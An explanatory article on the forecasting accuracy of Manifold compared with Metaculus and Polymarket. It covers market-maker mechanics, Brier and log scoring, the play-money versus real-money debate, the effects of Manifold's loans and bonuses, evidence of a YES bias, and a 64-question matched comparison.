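# How accurate is Manifold Markets? Its calibration record compared with Metaculus and Polymarket

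## How the three platforms produce probabilities, and how forecasts are scored

Manifold, formerly Manifold Markets, is a prediction market website where people bet on future events with a play currency called mana. Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded it in December 2021. Users buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and readers take the current share price as the probability of that event. Anyone can write a question, so topics range from wars, elections and AI to whether a particular user will read *War and Peace* this year.

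People usually compare Manifold's probabilities with those of Polymarket and Metaculus. Polymarket, which dates from 2020, is a prediction market that uses real money. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) puts Polymarket's 2024 trading volume at about $7 billion. Metaculus has no trading. Its users enter probabilities, and the site combines them. A figure of 70% is supposed to mean the same thing on all three sites, but each site produces it differently, and it can go wrong in different ways.

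### Trading against a pool on Manifold

A YES share on Manifold pays 1 mana if the event happens and nothing if it does not, and a NO share does the reverse. Someone who thinks an event is 75% likely should pay up to 0.75 mana for a YES share. New users get 1,000 mana free and can buy more, but according to Manifold's *FAQ* they cannot convert it to cash. In 2023 and early 2024, users could convert 100 mana into a $1 donation to charity, until Manifold cut the rate tenfold. For a few months, ending in February 2025, Manifold also ran markets in Sweepcash, a second currency that users could redeem for dollars at roughly one to one. Forecasters still disagree about whether betting real money makes prices more accurate.

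On Manifold, the person who writes a question normally also resolves it and may use personal judgment; moderators overturn a ruling only in exceptional cases. On Metaculus, administrators resolve every public question. An accuracy figure for Manifold therefore compares prices with the rulings of thousands of question writers, which may not always match what happened.

Manifold first matches a bet with any limit orders, which are other users' standing offers to trade at a chosen price. Any part of the bet left over goes to an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of YES and NO shares and always quotes a price. Economists proposed such programs for markets with few traders, because they let a person bet without waiting for someone to take the other side. How far a bet moves the price depends on the size of the pool.

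In a simplified constant-product market maker, with no limit orders or fees, a pool of *y* YES shares and *n* NO shares gives YES a price of *n*/(*n* + *y*), and every trade must keep the product *y* × *n* constant. Suppose the pool starts with 100 of each, so the price is 50%, and a trader spends 50 mana on YES. The market maker turns the 50 mana into 50 YES and 50 NO shares (a pair is always worth 1 mana, because one of the two will pay), which brings the pool to 150 of each. It then gives the trader YES shares until the product is back at 10,000. This leaves 66.7 YES shares in the pool, so the trader receives 83.3, at an average of 0.60 mana each. The new price is 150/216.7, or about 69%.

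If the pool instead starts with 1,000 shares of each kind, the same 50 mana buys 97.6 shares at an average of 0.51 mana each. The price ends at about 52%, a rise of about two points, compared with 19 in the smaller market.

Under this rule, pushing YES up to a price *P* from a balanced pool with *L* shares of each kind costs *L* × (√(*P*/(1 − *P*)) − 1) mana. Getting to 90% takes 200 mana in the small pool and 2,000 in the large one. A newcomer who spent all 1,000 free mana on one question could push the price past 99% in the small pool or to 80% in the large one. One trader can therefore set the price of a thin market, and it will stay there until someone else notices and chooses to trade it back.

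Rasooly, of Sciences Po and the Paris School of Economics, and Rozzi, of the University of Siena, tested how long Manifold prices take to revert after someone pushes them. Between December 2023 and April 2024 they took 817 markets and, at random, bought YES until the price rose five points, bought NO until it fell five points, or did nothing. This put the YES and NO groups 10 points apart. The gap was still about 7.5 points after a week and 5.6 after 60 days. Within a week, prices went a third of the way back in markets with more traders than the median, and 17% of the way in the others. Prices reverted faster on questions that also existed on Metaculus (47% against 23%), presumably because traders had another forecast to look at, though that difference is on the edge of statistical significance. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets that would have cost more than 200 mana (then worth $2) to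 move and markets with fewer than ten traders, so their sample contains neither Manifold's deepest questions nor its emptiest. We also can't infer much about large price errors from these small ones, because traders have less reason to correct a price of 55% that should be 50% than a price of 95% that should be 50%.

Large traders can have the same effect with honest intentions. In *What can we learn from scoring different election forecasts?*, the blogger firstsigma describes holding by far the largest position on a Democratic Senate in Manifold's 2022 election markets, and substantially moving the probability on one of the site's more prominent questions.

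For yes-or-no questions, Manifold uses a more general version of the formula above, called Maniswap. Under the simple rule, a person who opens a question at 33% with 100 mana puts 100 YES shares but only 50 NO shares into the pool, with 50 NO shares left over. Maniswap instead holds *y*^*p* × *n*^(1−*p*) constant and sets *p* to suit the opening price, so that all 200 shares can go into the pool. When a question opens at 50%, *p* is one half and the two rules are the same. The Manifold user Eliza confirmed in *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* (2025) that yes-or-no markets still ran on Maniswap in October 2025, and added that inflation had made 1,000 mana worth about what 100 used to be. A 1,000-mana pool is therefore a thinner market now than it was in 2023.

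### Orders on Polymarket, medians on Metaculus

Polymarket once used an automated market maker too, but it now runs an order book, a list of everyone's open offers to buy and sell. The displayed probability is the midpoint between the highest price anyone will pay (the bid) and the lowest price anyone will accept (the ask). In an example from Polymarket's documentation, a bid of $0.34 and an ask of $0.40 produce a displayed price of $0.37, or 37%. If the gap is wider than ten cents, the site shows the price of the last trade instead.

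The probability Polymarket displays may not be a price at which anyone can trade. If buying costs 40 cents and selling brings in 34, someone who believes the probability is 39% has no reason to trade, so the displayed 37% is compatible with any belief between 34% and 40%. On a busy question, the gap between the two prices shrinks to about a cent and the problem disappears. On a quiet one, the gap can be several cents wide, or Polymarket may display the price of an old trade from before the latest news. Thin markets are unreliable on both sites, but the typical fault on Manifold is a price that one person has pushed, while on Polymarket it is a price that is out of date.

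Metaculus avoids both by not having prices. Its forecasters "do not buy shares or stake any money", as Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* puts it, but compete for leaderboard places, medals and some cash prizes in tournaments. The main figure, the Community Prediction, is a median of their forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. Metaculus hides it for a while after a question opens so that the first few guesses do not anchor everyone else. Ignoring the recency weights, the median of forecasts at 80%, 60% and 20% is 60%, and it stays at 60% if the lowest forecast drops to 1%. One person therefore can't pull the median away from the other forecasts just by being more extreme. This protects against cranks, but it also means, as firstsigma points out, that a forecast somebody entered in two seconds counts for as much as one from somebody who spent months modelling the question. In a market,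 the second person would probably bet more.

Until November 2024, Metaculus also calculated a separate aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which weighted forecasters by their track records. The two could differ a good deal on a single question, so older comparisons need to specify which one they used.

PredictIt and FiveThirtyEight also appear in election comparisons. In 2022, PredictIt was a real-money prediction market with high fees and low limits on each person's stake. FiveThirtyEight was a news site that fed polls, together with economic and political background data, into a statistical model of each race.

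### Calibration and the scoring rules

The most common test of a forecaster is calibration. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% probability should happen. Manifold's *Calibration* page plots the forecast probability against the share of questions that resolved YES, so a perfectly calibrated record lies on the diagonal.

Calibration alone is a weak test. If 40% of a set of questions resolve YES, a forecaster who answers 40% to every one is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which questions are more likely to resolve YES. A useful forecaster also has to separate the questions that will resolve YES from those that will not, and measuring this requires a score on each question.

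The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. A platform's score is the average across its questions.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for everything else, so higher is better. The two scores mostly agree about ordinary forecasts and part company over very confident ones:

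| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not | Log, event happens | Log, event does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | −0.05 | −3.00 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.91 |

A wrong forecast of 99.9% has a Brier score less than 0.02 higher than a wrong forecast of 99%, but its log score is 2.3 lower. At 100%, the log score for a wrong forecast is minus infinity. One such error would make a platform's average minus infinity too, so people who use the log score cap the forecasts first. In a 2025 question on Manifold, a student planning to compare Polymarket and Manifold proposed keeping Polymarket's prices between 1% and 99% for this reason. Metaculus only accepts forecasts from 0.1% to 99.9%. Which score is fairer depends on how the forecasts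 are used. For someone deciding whether to insure against a disaster, the difference between a 1 in 100 and a 1 in 1,000 chance is crucial, but it barely changes the Brier score.

Both scores are "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best score on average by reporting what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of a rule that isn't proper, which awards forecasters the probability they put on the correct answer. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, a forecaster who honestly answers 17% would average 0.72 under that rule, and one who understates the chance as 5% would average 0.80.

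### Why scores from different questions cannot be ranked

If events of some kind happen with frequency *q* and a forecaster gives each of them probability *f*, the average Brier score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*f* − *q*)². The second term is the forecaster's error. The first is the uncertainty left in the questions, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster averages *q*(1 − *q*). That average is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 on questions the forecaster puts at 70%, and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 on questions at 95%.

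So the same perfect forecaster scores more than four times worse on the first set of questions. A mediocre forecaster can even beat a perfect one by answering easier questions. Somebody who says 85% about events that happen 95% of the time is off by ten points on every question, and still averages 0.0575. The gap between the 0.174 that Manifold publishes for its own questions and the 0.108 that Metaculus reports for its Community Prediction in 2021 therefore doesn't show that Metaculus forecasts better, though it may. Manifold lets anyone ask anything, while moderators pick the questions on Metaculus, so the two sets will not be equally hard.

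The Brier skill score partly solves this problem by comparing a forecaster with one who always forecasts the base rate, the share of questions that resolve YES. If 40% resolve YES, the base-rate forecaster's average Brier score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A platform that scores 0.18 on those questions has a score a quarter lower, so its skill score is 0.25. If only 10% resolve YES, the base-rate forecaster scores 0.09, and a platform that also scores 0.09 has a skill score of zero, even though its raw Brier score is half the first platform's.

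The correction doesn't account for differences in difficulty between questions with the same base rate. Suppose two sets of questions both have a base rate of 50%, but in the first, half the events are 95% likely and half are 5% likely, while in the second, half are 70% likely and half are 30% likely. A forecaster who gives the exact probabilities would earn a skill score of 0.81 on the first set and 0.16 on the second. A clean comparison therefore requires matched questions, which cover the same events with essentially the same resolution criteria on each platform.

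Even on the same questions, platforms should be compared using forecasts made at the same time, because forecasts improve as the outcome approaches and more news comes in. Suppose a calibrated forecast is 50% today and tomorrow's news will move it to either 90% or 10%. The expected Brier score is 0.25 today and will be 0.09 tomorrow, with no change in skill. A platform whose forecast is taken on the eve of an election therefore has an advantage over one whose forecast is taken a month earlier.

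Researchers differ on when to measure a forecast. The student planned to take both prices one week before resolution. This brings in some hindsight, because nobody knows the resolution date in advance, and a question like "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" can resolve early only if the answer is YES. When both platforms have the same question, the distortion at least affects both. Metaculus scores its forecasters over the whole scheduled life of a question, counting zero for any time left after an early resolution, so that nobody can gain a better score by forecasting high at the start and low at the end. An average score over a question's life will usually look worse than a score from its final day, even for the same forecasts.

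## The case for and against play-money forecasts

People who trust Polymarket more than Manifold usually do so because Polymarket's traders can lose real money. Others think play money works just as well, and some think the currency matters much less than how a market is run and who trades on it.

### Incentives with and without real money

*Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) says that a prediction market has to get people to reveal what they believe, get them to do research, and combine their opinions into one price.

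Real money should help most by rewarding research. If a trader works out that a share selling for 50 cents is worth 60, buying 10,000 of them makes $1,000 on average, and the purchase also pushes the price towards the right answer. On Manifold, the same work earns mana, which is play money. If profits are big enough, people can forecast for a living, and a few already do on Polymarket, according to firstsigma, a Manifold user and frequent trader who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. firstsigma adds that if Manifold's prices were more accurate, traders could profit by using them to bet on a real-money market, so in theory real-money prices should already include whatever Manifold's traders know. When Manifold's founders first let users donate winnings to charity, they also said that prediction markets succeed when people have to bet something they value.

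Defenders of play money argue that it can give more influence to people who have forecast well before. Traders who stake more have more influence on the price, and on a real-money site the amount they can stake depends on their salary or inheritance as well as their skill. On an ideal play-money site, everyone starts with the same balance and can increase it only by forecasting well. firstsigma considers this perhaps the biggest advantage of play money.

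Another advantage is that nobody pays tax on mana. Suppose a trader pays 30% tax on winnings and gets no relief for losses. A 50-cent share then brings a profit of 35 cents or a loss of 50, so it is worth buying only if the event is more than 59% likely. The same threshold applies to NO shares if the event doesn't happen, so the price could stay at 50% even if every trader thought the true probability was 42% or 58%.

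Emile Servan-Schreiber, who has made his living from prediction markets for 25 years, thinks design matters more than money. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026), he points to the Good Judgment Project, a US intelligence-funded tournament that paid its forecasters a few hundred dollars, trained them, put them in teams and gave more weight to those with good records. By his account, the best of them beat professional intelligence analysts by 30%. The economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz also treat real money as one design choice among several, alongside the wording of contracts and the matching of buyers with sellers, according to NBER's *Can Markets Predict the Future?*

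firstsigma puts more weight on the users. In 2022, a separate Manifold site, set up for a tournament by the Salem Center, ran on the same mechanics with its own play currency, yet it gave Republicans a 74% chance of taking the Senate when the main site gave them 58%.

### Did mana follow forecasting skill?

The argument that play money weights traders better only works if forecasting is the main way to get rich. In 2024, a critic argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that on Manifold it wasn't. The critic traded on Manifold daily, ranked reasonably well on both Manifold and Metaculus, and took no pay from either. Besides comparing the two sites' accuracy scores, the critic listed six ways in which poor forecasters could keep or gain mana. Manifold user replied that changes Manifold had made that spring dealt with most of them:

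| Source of mana | The critic's objection | Manifold user's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Buying it | Manifold wants bad forecasters to pay to keep playing | Still true, but real-money markets have bad traders too, and they give good ones a reason to trade |
| Creator bonuses | Manifold rewarded engaging questions, which need not be useful ones | Creators now fund their own markets and earn back only fees |
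| "Whalebait" | Some markets were only about guessing what very rich users would spend | Manifold hides these markets and leaves them out of its trader rankings |
| Personal markets | People earned mana by doing tasks they had set for themselves | Creators pay for the pool and traders pay fees, so these markets no longer create mana |
| Loans | Users could gamble themselves into debt, abandon the account and open another | Manifold has stopped lending |
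| Known news | Markets stayed open after the answer was public | This still happens, but creators now close markets sooner to save their own mana |

By Manifold user's count, only about one and a half of the six problems were left. (Manifold user sometimes writes "we" when talking about the site, so this may not be an outsider's view.)

The two also disagreed about how much the old mana still mattered. The critic pointed out that Manifold hadn't taken back anyone's earlier gains, and the Manifold user answered that bad forecasters had mostly lost theirs anyway. The biggest winner of the most notorious whalebait market, *Whales vs Minnows*, had since lost everything on bad predictions, while the runner-up was still the site's third-best trader with whalebait excluded. The Manifold user also said that two of the top traders were ten times richer than the richest question writers who weren't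 top traders. These points are a fair reason to doubt that old bonuses were distorting prices much by 2024, though they rest on one user's reading of the leaderboards.

The critic replied that the changes had created new problems. Trading fees make small errors not worth correcting. A Manifold user put the fee at about 3.5% for a trade at 50%, or 0.0175 mana on a half-mana share, so it should distort the price by at most about 1.8 percentage points. The loss of loans was more serious. The Manifold user agreed that long-dated questions were a big problem, but argued that the old loans had only hidden the problem by letting people borrow too much.

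### Why long-dated prices drift

In February 2022, Manifold gave a wrestler who hadn't announced a campaign a 9% chance of becoming president. Traders had little to gain by correcting that price. Scott Alexander calculated in Astral Codex Ten's *Play Money And Reputation Systems* (2022) that a new user who bet their whole balance of 1,000 mana against the wrestler would lower the price only to 2% and would earn 35 mana after two and a half years.

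The problem gets worse the longer traders have to wait. Suppose everyone agrees that an event has probability *p*, but they value a mana paid when the market resolves at only *d* mana today, because they could have used it for other bets in the meantime. Nobody will pay more than *dp* for a YES share or *d*(1 − *p*) for a NO share, so nobody will correct a price between *dp* and 1 − *d*(1 − *p*). If *d* is 0.9 and the event is 1% likely, the price can be anything from 0.9% to 10.9%. Prices can therefore be far too high for unlikely events and far too low for near-certain ones.

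Loans help because they return part of the stake early. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* describes a version that lent traders 1% of their remaining stake each day, to be repaid when the question resolved, and argues that it did little good. In its example, a trader who discounts the future by 1% a day bets 100 mana on a coin flip that resolves in a week. The bet is worth −6.8 mana without loans and −6.6 with them. A week is too short for loans to do much, but for a one-year bet by a trader who discounts by 0.1% a day, the same formula gives about −31 without loans and −9 with them. So loans greatly reduced the loss from waiting on long questions, though they didn't eliminate it.

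Real-money markets have this problem too. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen studied 1,787 markets on Intrade, a former real-money exchange, and found biases of 4.7 to 10.9 points in those with more than 100 days to run, according to *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline*. Since September 2025, Polymarket has paid 4% a year on some long-term political positions, which partly compensates traders for waiting. Metaculus avoids the problem because its forecasters don't tie up money.

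### The end of cash prizes and the return of loans

Manifold made its 2024 changes to prepare for cash prizes. Manifold's *Why pivot* explained that the site wasn't working as a business and that real money could save it. Offering cash meant treating mana as a debt the company might have to pay, and Manifold called the tenfold cut in mana's exchange rate the least bad way to manage that debt. Its plan relied on US sweepstakes law, which allows some prize contests where gambling would be illegal.

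Manifold introduced the prizes in September 2024 by giving selected questions a second market in Sweepcash, on the same page as the mana market. According to Manifold's *Sweepstakes FAQ*, these markets were open only to US residents who had proved their identity, with some places excluded. Manifold later ended the sweepstakes. Under the closing notice in its *Sweepstakes are here*, only Sweepcash markets due to close before 3 March 2025 stayed open, and users had until 28 March to withdraw or donate their balances.

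In a letter to investors that month, the chief executive, Stephen Grugett, said that fewer people had used the cash markets than Manifold expected and that these markets made the site more confusing. US rules had also changed to leave more room for real-money election and sports markets, and Grugett thought established exchanges such as Kalshi were better placed to benefit. Manifold went back to play money alone. A betting-review site's *Manifold Markets Review* (Osieczanek), updated in late 2026, says users can donate mana to approved charities, although Manifold's own FAQ doesn't mention donations.

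Since then, Manifold has brought back some of the bonuses it removed in 2024. According to its FAQ, it now gives users 100 mana a week for creating a market, up to 25 a day for making a prediction and 5 a day for sharing a market. Someone who predicts and shares every day can collect nearly 11,000 mana a year, eleven times the starting balance, however bad their predictions are. A trader with about 120,000 mana, commenting on Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), reported making around 4,000 a month. The bonuses would matter little to that trader, but they let a bad forecaster keep trading indefinitely.

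Manifold has also brought back loans. Any user can claim a free loan each day, worth 1–3% of their positions, until their total debt equals their equity (the value of their portfolio minus what they owe). Members on the most expensive plan can borrow up to three times their equity, partly through loans at 0.03% a day. Manifold warns that balances can go negative, so the Manifold user's answer about debt is no longer correct.

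Borrowing can also let bad forecasters keep moving prices. According to *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025), one user borrowed heavily from Manifold and from other traders, then lost the mana betting on Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and the Canadian Conservatives. The user tried to repay the debt with the proceeds of a wrongly resolved market on the Canadian election, but the transfers were reversed, leaving a shortfall of about 5 million mana.

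A shortage of loans makes traders less willing to correct prices. One trader with 120,000 mana reported raising the minimum edge they needed for a bet from 1.8% to 4% after free loans became scarce in late 2025. In January 2026, Manifold tried paying 5% annual interest on open positions, which would have rewarded people for waiting. It soon stopped, partly because users were creating fake markets to collect the interest.

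### Results from other play-money markets

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues knew of no earlier real-world test that directly compared play-money and real-money markets. For 14 weeks in 2003, they recorded prices for 208 American football games on TradeSports, a real-money exchange, and NewsFutures, a play-money one, using the last trade before noon on game day. The two sites were about equally accurate, with root mean squared errors of 0.468 for TradeSports and 0.467 for NewsFutures, which correspond to Brier scores of about 0.219 and 0.218. The researchers also entered both sets of prices in a contest against 1,947 people, where NewsFutures ranked 11th and TradeSports 12th after the 14 weeks.

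Servan-Schreiber ran NewsFutures, so he had an interest in the result, but his co-author Wolfers had bet him a bottle of wine that real money would win. The result is relevant to Manifold because NewsFutures, like Manifold, gave free currency to traders whose balances ran low. Some skilled traders still built up as much as 20,000 times the starting allowance, so the handouts did not keep good forecasters from gaining influence.

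Football is an easy subject for play-money markets, though, because fans follow it for fun, newspapers cover every team, and traders on either site could look up bookmakers' odds. The two sites' prices differed by only 3.4 points on average, so neither could have been much more accurate than the other.

Rosenbloom and Notz (2006) tested a wider range of events, using a version of the sequential probability ratio test, which adds up the evidence event by event until it clearly favours one side. *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets* (Gruca, Berg and Cipriano, 2008) reports their results. Real-money markets were significantly better than play-money markets at predicting whether the Dow Jones share index would rise or fall each day, and also did better on a small mixed set that included politics, golf and tennis. There was no significant difference on baseball, basketball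 and hockey. Rosenbloom and Notz suggested that bookmakers' odds help traders in both kinds of market on team sports, while people with private knowledge of other subjects trade where they can profit from it. They also suggested that losing traders run out of money on real-money sites but stay on play-money ones. Their findings are the clearest evidence here against play money, and finding no difference on football doesn't refute them.

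Gruca and colleagues then compared forecasts of the box-office takings of 19 films between 1998 and 2007. Forecasts from the play-money Hollywood Stock Exchange were off by about 31% on average and those from the real-money Iowa Electronic Market by about 41%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Gruca and Berg worked at the University of Iowa, which ran the real-money market. The comparison was a weak test of real stakes because in nine of the 19 markets all the traders were business students betting with $5 or $10 they had been given.

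They also checked whether a play-money market becomes more accurate as good forecasters gain a larger share of the mana, or its equivalent. They found no significant improvement on the Hollywood Stock Exchange across more than 500 films from 1999 to 2002. They suggest that new, less knowledgeable traders may have kept joining, so even a market that rewards skill may not become more accurate with age.

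### Hypermind's 2026 comparison

The largest recent study covers Hypermind, a play-money site that Servan-Schreiber launched in 2014. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) analysed all 1,141 resolved Hypermind markets with a clear winner, which had attracted about a million trades. Their average Brier score, measured halfway through each market's life, was 0.119.

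For comparison, Servan-Schreiber took 259 Polymarket markets and 183 Kalshi markets from Brier.fyi, an independent project that looks for similar questions on different sites. Polymarket scored 0.165 and Kalshi 0.199, but both did worst on sport, which makes up only 3% of Hypermind's markets. He therefore reweighted their averages to match Hypermind's mix of topics, which was 70% elections and geopolitics and 21% economics. That improved Polymarket's score to 0.155 and Kalshi's to 0.151.

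Hypermind still came out ahead after the adjustment, but the questions weren't matched, and the markets ran in different years and for different lengths of time. Servan-Schreiber concludes only that the three sites are in the same range.

Hypermind may also have scored better because Servan-Schreiber scored each answer separately on questions with several possible answers, and unlikely answers are easy to score well on. Someone who gives five equally matched candidates 20% each gets an average Brier score of 0.16 without knowing anything about them, while someone who gives 50% to each answer of a two-answer question gets 0.25. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Hypermind's two-answer markets alone averaged about 0.125 from opening to close.

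Servan-Schreiber has a commercial interest in showing that play money works. Hypermind's rules are also stricter than Manifold's. Everyone on Hypermind starts with the same balance, and anyone who loses it gets no refill, so bad forecasters drop out. The best traders share a few thousand euros a year in proportion to their play-money profits. Manifold sells, lends and gives away mana, and no longer pays out cash, so we can't infer the accuracy of its prices from Hypermind's score.

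## Manifold's calibration data and its results on shared questions

### Manifold's published score

In January 2026, Manifold reported a Brier score of 0.174 on its calibration page, and a later copy of the page gives 0.173. On an earlier version, Manifold called any score between 0.1 and 0.2 "very good", which is a generous standard. About 36% of Manifold's yes-or-no questions resolve YES, so someone who answered 36% every time would score 0.23. Manifold's score is roughly a quarter lower (lower is better), although the 36% comes from a different sample of questions.

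Every hour, Manifold calculates the score from a sample of 2% of all past trades on resolved yes-or-no questions with 15 or more traders. The sample contains about 90,000 trades. Each trade counts as one forecast, equal to the average of the prices before and after it.

This method gives heavily traded questions most of the weight. A question with 2,000 trades counts 100 times as much as one with 20, and a question with 14 traders doesn't count. The cut-off is reasonable because Manifold says its calibration stops improving between 10 and 20 traders. But the score doesn't cover the site's many smaller questions, where one person can easily set the price.

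Counting trades also gives a lot of weight to brief mistakes. Suppose a question that will resolve NO stays at 10% for a month, until someone pushes it to 50% and another trader pushes it back a minute later. Both trades count as 30% forecasts and score 0.09. The month at 10% would score 0.01, but it isn't counted. Manifold therefore suggests that its markets may be more accurate than the score implies, because traders usually correct large errors immediately. But a wrong price isn't counted either if nobody trades, and Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment showed that five-point errors can last for weeks.

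Manifold has also advertised that its forecasts are, on average, within 4 percentage points of the true probability. Nobody can observe the true probability of a single event, so this presumably refers to the distance between the dots on the calibration chart and the diagonal. Individual forecasts can be much further off. If half the questions priced at 60% should have been at 80% and the other half at 40%, their dot would still be on the diagonal.

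### Why other platforms' scores look better

Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets Are Very Accurate* reports a Brier score of 0.058 for Polymarket, a third of Manifold's. An analyst at Dune, a blockchain data company, calculated it by scoring about 90,000 predictions 12 hours before resolution, when many outcomes are already close to certain. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket* gives a lower score, 0.025, for a different set of 7,661 markets.

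Polymarket's lead disappears when forecasts are scored over a question's whole life. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) collected forecasts from several platforms and averaged their scores over every point when a forecast was available. Polymarket scored 0.158 on 7,123 yes-or-no questions, Manifold 0.155 on 20,319 and Metaculus 0.130 on 4,862. These results show how much the 0.058 depends on when forecasts were scored. They don't show that Manifold and Polymarket are equally accurate, because the platforms' questions still differed.

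In 2024, *Manifold Markets isn't very good* compared a Metaculus score of 0.111 with Manifold's score at the time, 0.168. Metaculus's score also depends on how it is calculated. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* gives 0.122 for the Metaculus Prediction and 0.127 for the Community Prediction when both are scored at all times. Metaculus also selects its questions, so these figures can't show which site is more accurate.

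### Do Manifold's prices overstate YES?

The critic also accused Manifold of a YES bias, meaning that it overstates the chance that things will happen. The most detailed test is *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, published on the forum LessWrong in August 2026. It used the AI model Opus 5 to download Manifold's resolved yes-or-no questions, then excluded about a third of them because they had lasted less than a week or attracted fewer than three traders.

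Three days after a question opened, prices were about 8 points too high on average. They were 6 points too high at the halfway point and 1 point too high three days before the question resolved.

A commenter pointed out that the filters used information nobody had when the forecasts were made, an error called look-ahead bias. This probably exaggerated the YES bias, because questions with a deadline can usually resolve early only if the answer is YES. Suppose 100 such questions are priced at 50% and 50 resolve YES, 10 of them in the first week. The prices are exactly right, but if we remove the 10 early ones, only 40 of the remaining 90 (44%) resolve YES, and the prices look almost six points too high.

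The author tried to fix this by filtering on each question's scheduled closing date, but found that Manifold overwrites that date when a question resolves early. Fixing the problem while keeping the same questions at all three times was harder than expected, so the author withdrew the post to rework it. There doesn't seem to be a corrected version, so the 8, 6 and 1 should be treated as provisional.

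The sample also contained 6,082 markets on New Year's resolutions for 2024. Only 16% of them resolved YES, and their early prices had a Brier skill score of −0.28, which is worse than forecasting 16% for every market. A 36% forecast for every resolution would have scored about the same, so a rough assumption is that these prices were 20 points too high. The resolutions would then have to make up 40% of the sample to explain the whole 8-point bias, and the sample would have to be only about 15,000 markets. The politics, technology and sports categories alone contain about 15,000 other markets, though some may be counted in more than one category. The resolutions therefore probably explain a good part of the bias but not all of it.

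*Crowds Believe in You* (2026) found that online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals, and tested whether a correction based on older markets could improve newer prices. Applied to prices one day after a market opened, the correction lowered the Brier score by only 2.5%. For final prices, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero. The main problem with these markets was that prices didn't separate the people who would succeed from those who would fail, which lowering every price can't fix.

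In 2024, a Manifold user replied to the critic, agreeing that the site once had a YES bias but arguing that it had gone. On Calibration City, an independent site that charts the accuracy of prediction markets, Manifold's midpoint prices from July 2023 onwards looked well calibrated. The user also ran a calculation on recent months and found only noise, while the same calculation on Manifold's whole history reproduced the old bias.

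Other evidence doesn't fit a simple pattern of early bias and later improvement. *Predicting the future with the power of the internet* reports that Vincent Luczkow, another Manifold user, checked midpoint prices in October 2022 and found them already almost perfectly calibrated. The New Year's resolution markets date from after the supposed improvement, but many could not resolve until the end of 2024, so the user's check would have missed them. The bias may have faded on ordinary questions and persisted on personal ones, but we'd need a corrected analysis split by year and topic to know.

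Some of the disagreement comes from which price is used to measure calibration. Suppose a group of questions starts at 50%, then moves to 90% halfway through, and 90% of them resolve YES. The later prices are perfectly calibrated, but the average price is 70%, which makes the market look underconfident. A commenter in *look at this calibration s-curve from calibration.city* found that switching from average prices to midpoint prices made Manifold look almost perfectly calibrated.

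A YES bias wouldn't be unique to play money. In the Dune analysis, Polymarket's prices were also slightly too high at almost every level, although *Empirical calibration of Polymarket* found that mid-range prices were too low.

### Which Manifold prices are most informative?

The LessWrong analysis also compared questions by trading volume, lifespan and topic. These results have the same look-ahead problem, but the differences are often large.

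Prices based on very little trading were barely more accurate than the base rate. Accuracy improved as volume rose from 100 to 10,000 mana, with most of the gain in the first 1,000. Above 10,000 mana it stopped improving, and early and midpoint prices became less accurate. The author first suspected that elections were the cause, but they turned out to be among the more predictable topics. One commenter suggested that people trade more on fun questions, which may be harder to predict. The pattern could also come from using total volume, because a question that stays uncertain for longer gives people more reasons to keep trading.

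For questions that would take a year to resolve, prices a few days after opening contained almost no information beyond the base rate. We'd expect this if traders don't want to tie up their mana for a year to correct a price. Near resolution, however, long-running questions had better skill scores than shorter ones.

Skill also varied a lot by topic:

| Topic | Markets | Resolved YES | Skill 3 days after opening | Skill at midpoint | Skill 3 days before resolution |
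|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 433 | 55% | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| US politics | 6,146 | 36% | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Sports | 3,412 | 41% | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| AI | 4,215 | 32% | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Wars | 1,191 | 21% | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Personal goals | 1,719 | 46% | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| New Year's resolutions, 2024 | 6,082 | 16% | −0.28 | 0.14 | 0.75 |

The price of a newly opened question about a war therefore differs in reliability from the price of one about US politics, even if the two prices are the same. This difference almost disappears shortly before resolution.

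### Manifold against Metaculus on 64 questions

An early comparison on matched questions favoured Metaculus. A Metaculus employee analysed 64 resolved yes-or-no questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold. The employee calculated time-averaged Brier scores for Manifold's price and Metaculus's Community Prediction over the period when both were available. Metaculus scored 0.084 and Manifold 0.107, and Metaculus was ahead on 48 of the 64.

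If Metaculus's forecasts had been exactly right, that gap would mean Manifold's were off by about 15 points on every question, or by much more on a few.

A paired t-test gave a p-value of 0.00013, and a rank-based test gave an even smaller one. The employee also drew 100,000 new sets of 64 from the same questions, allowing repeats, and Metaculus scored better in all of them. These tests treat the questions as independent, but many were about the war in Ukraine, and one unexpected turn in the war could have helped or hurt a platform on several questions at once. The evidence is therefore weaker than the p-values suggest.

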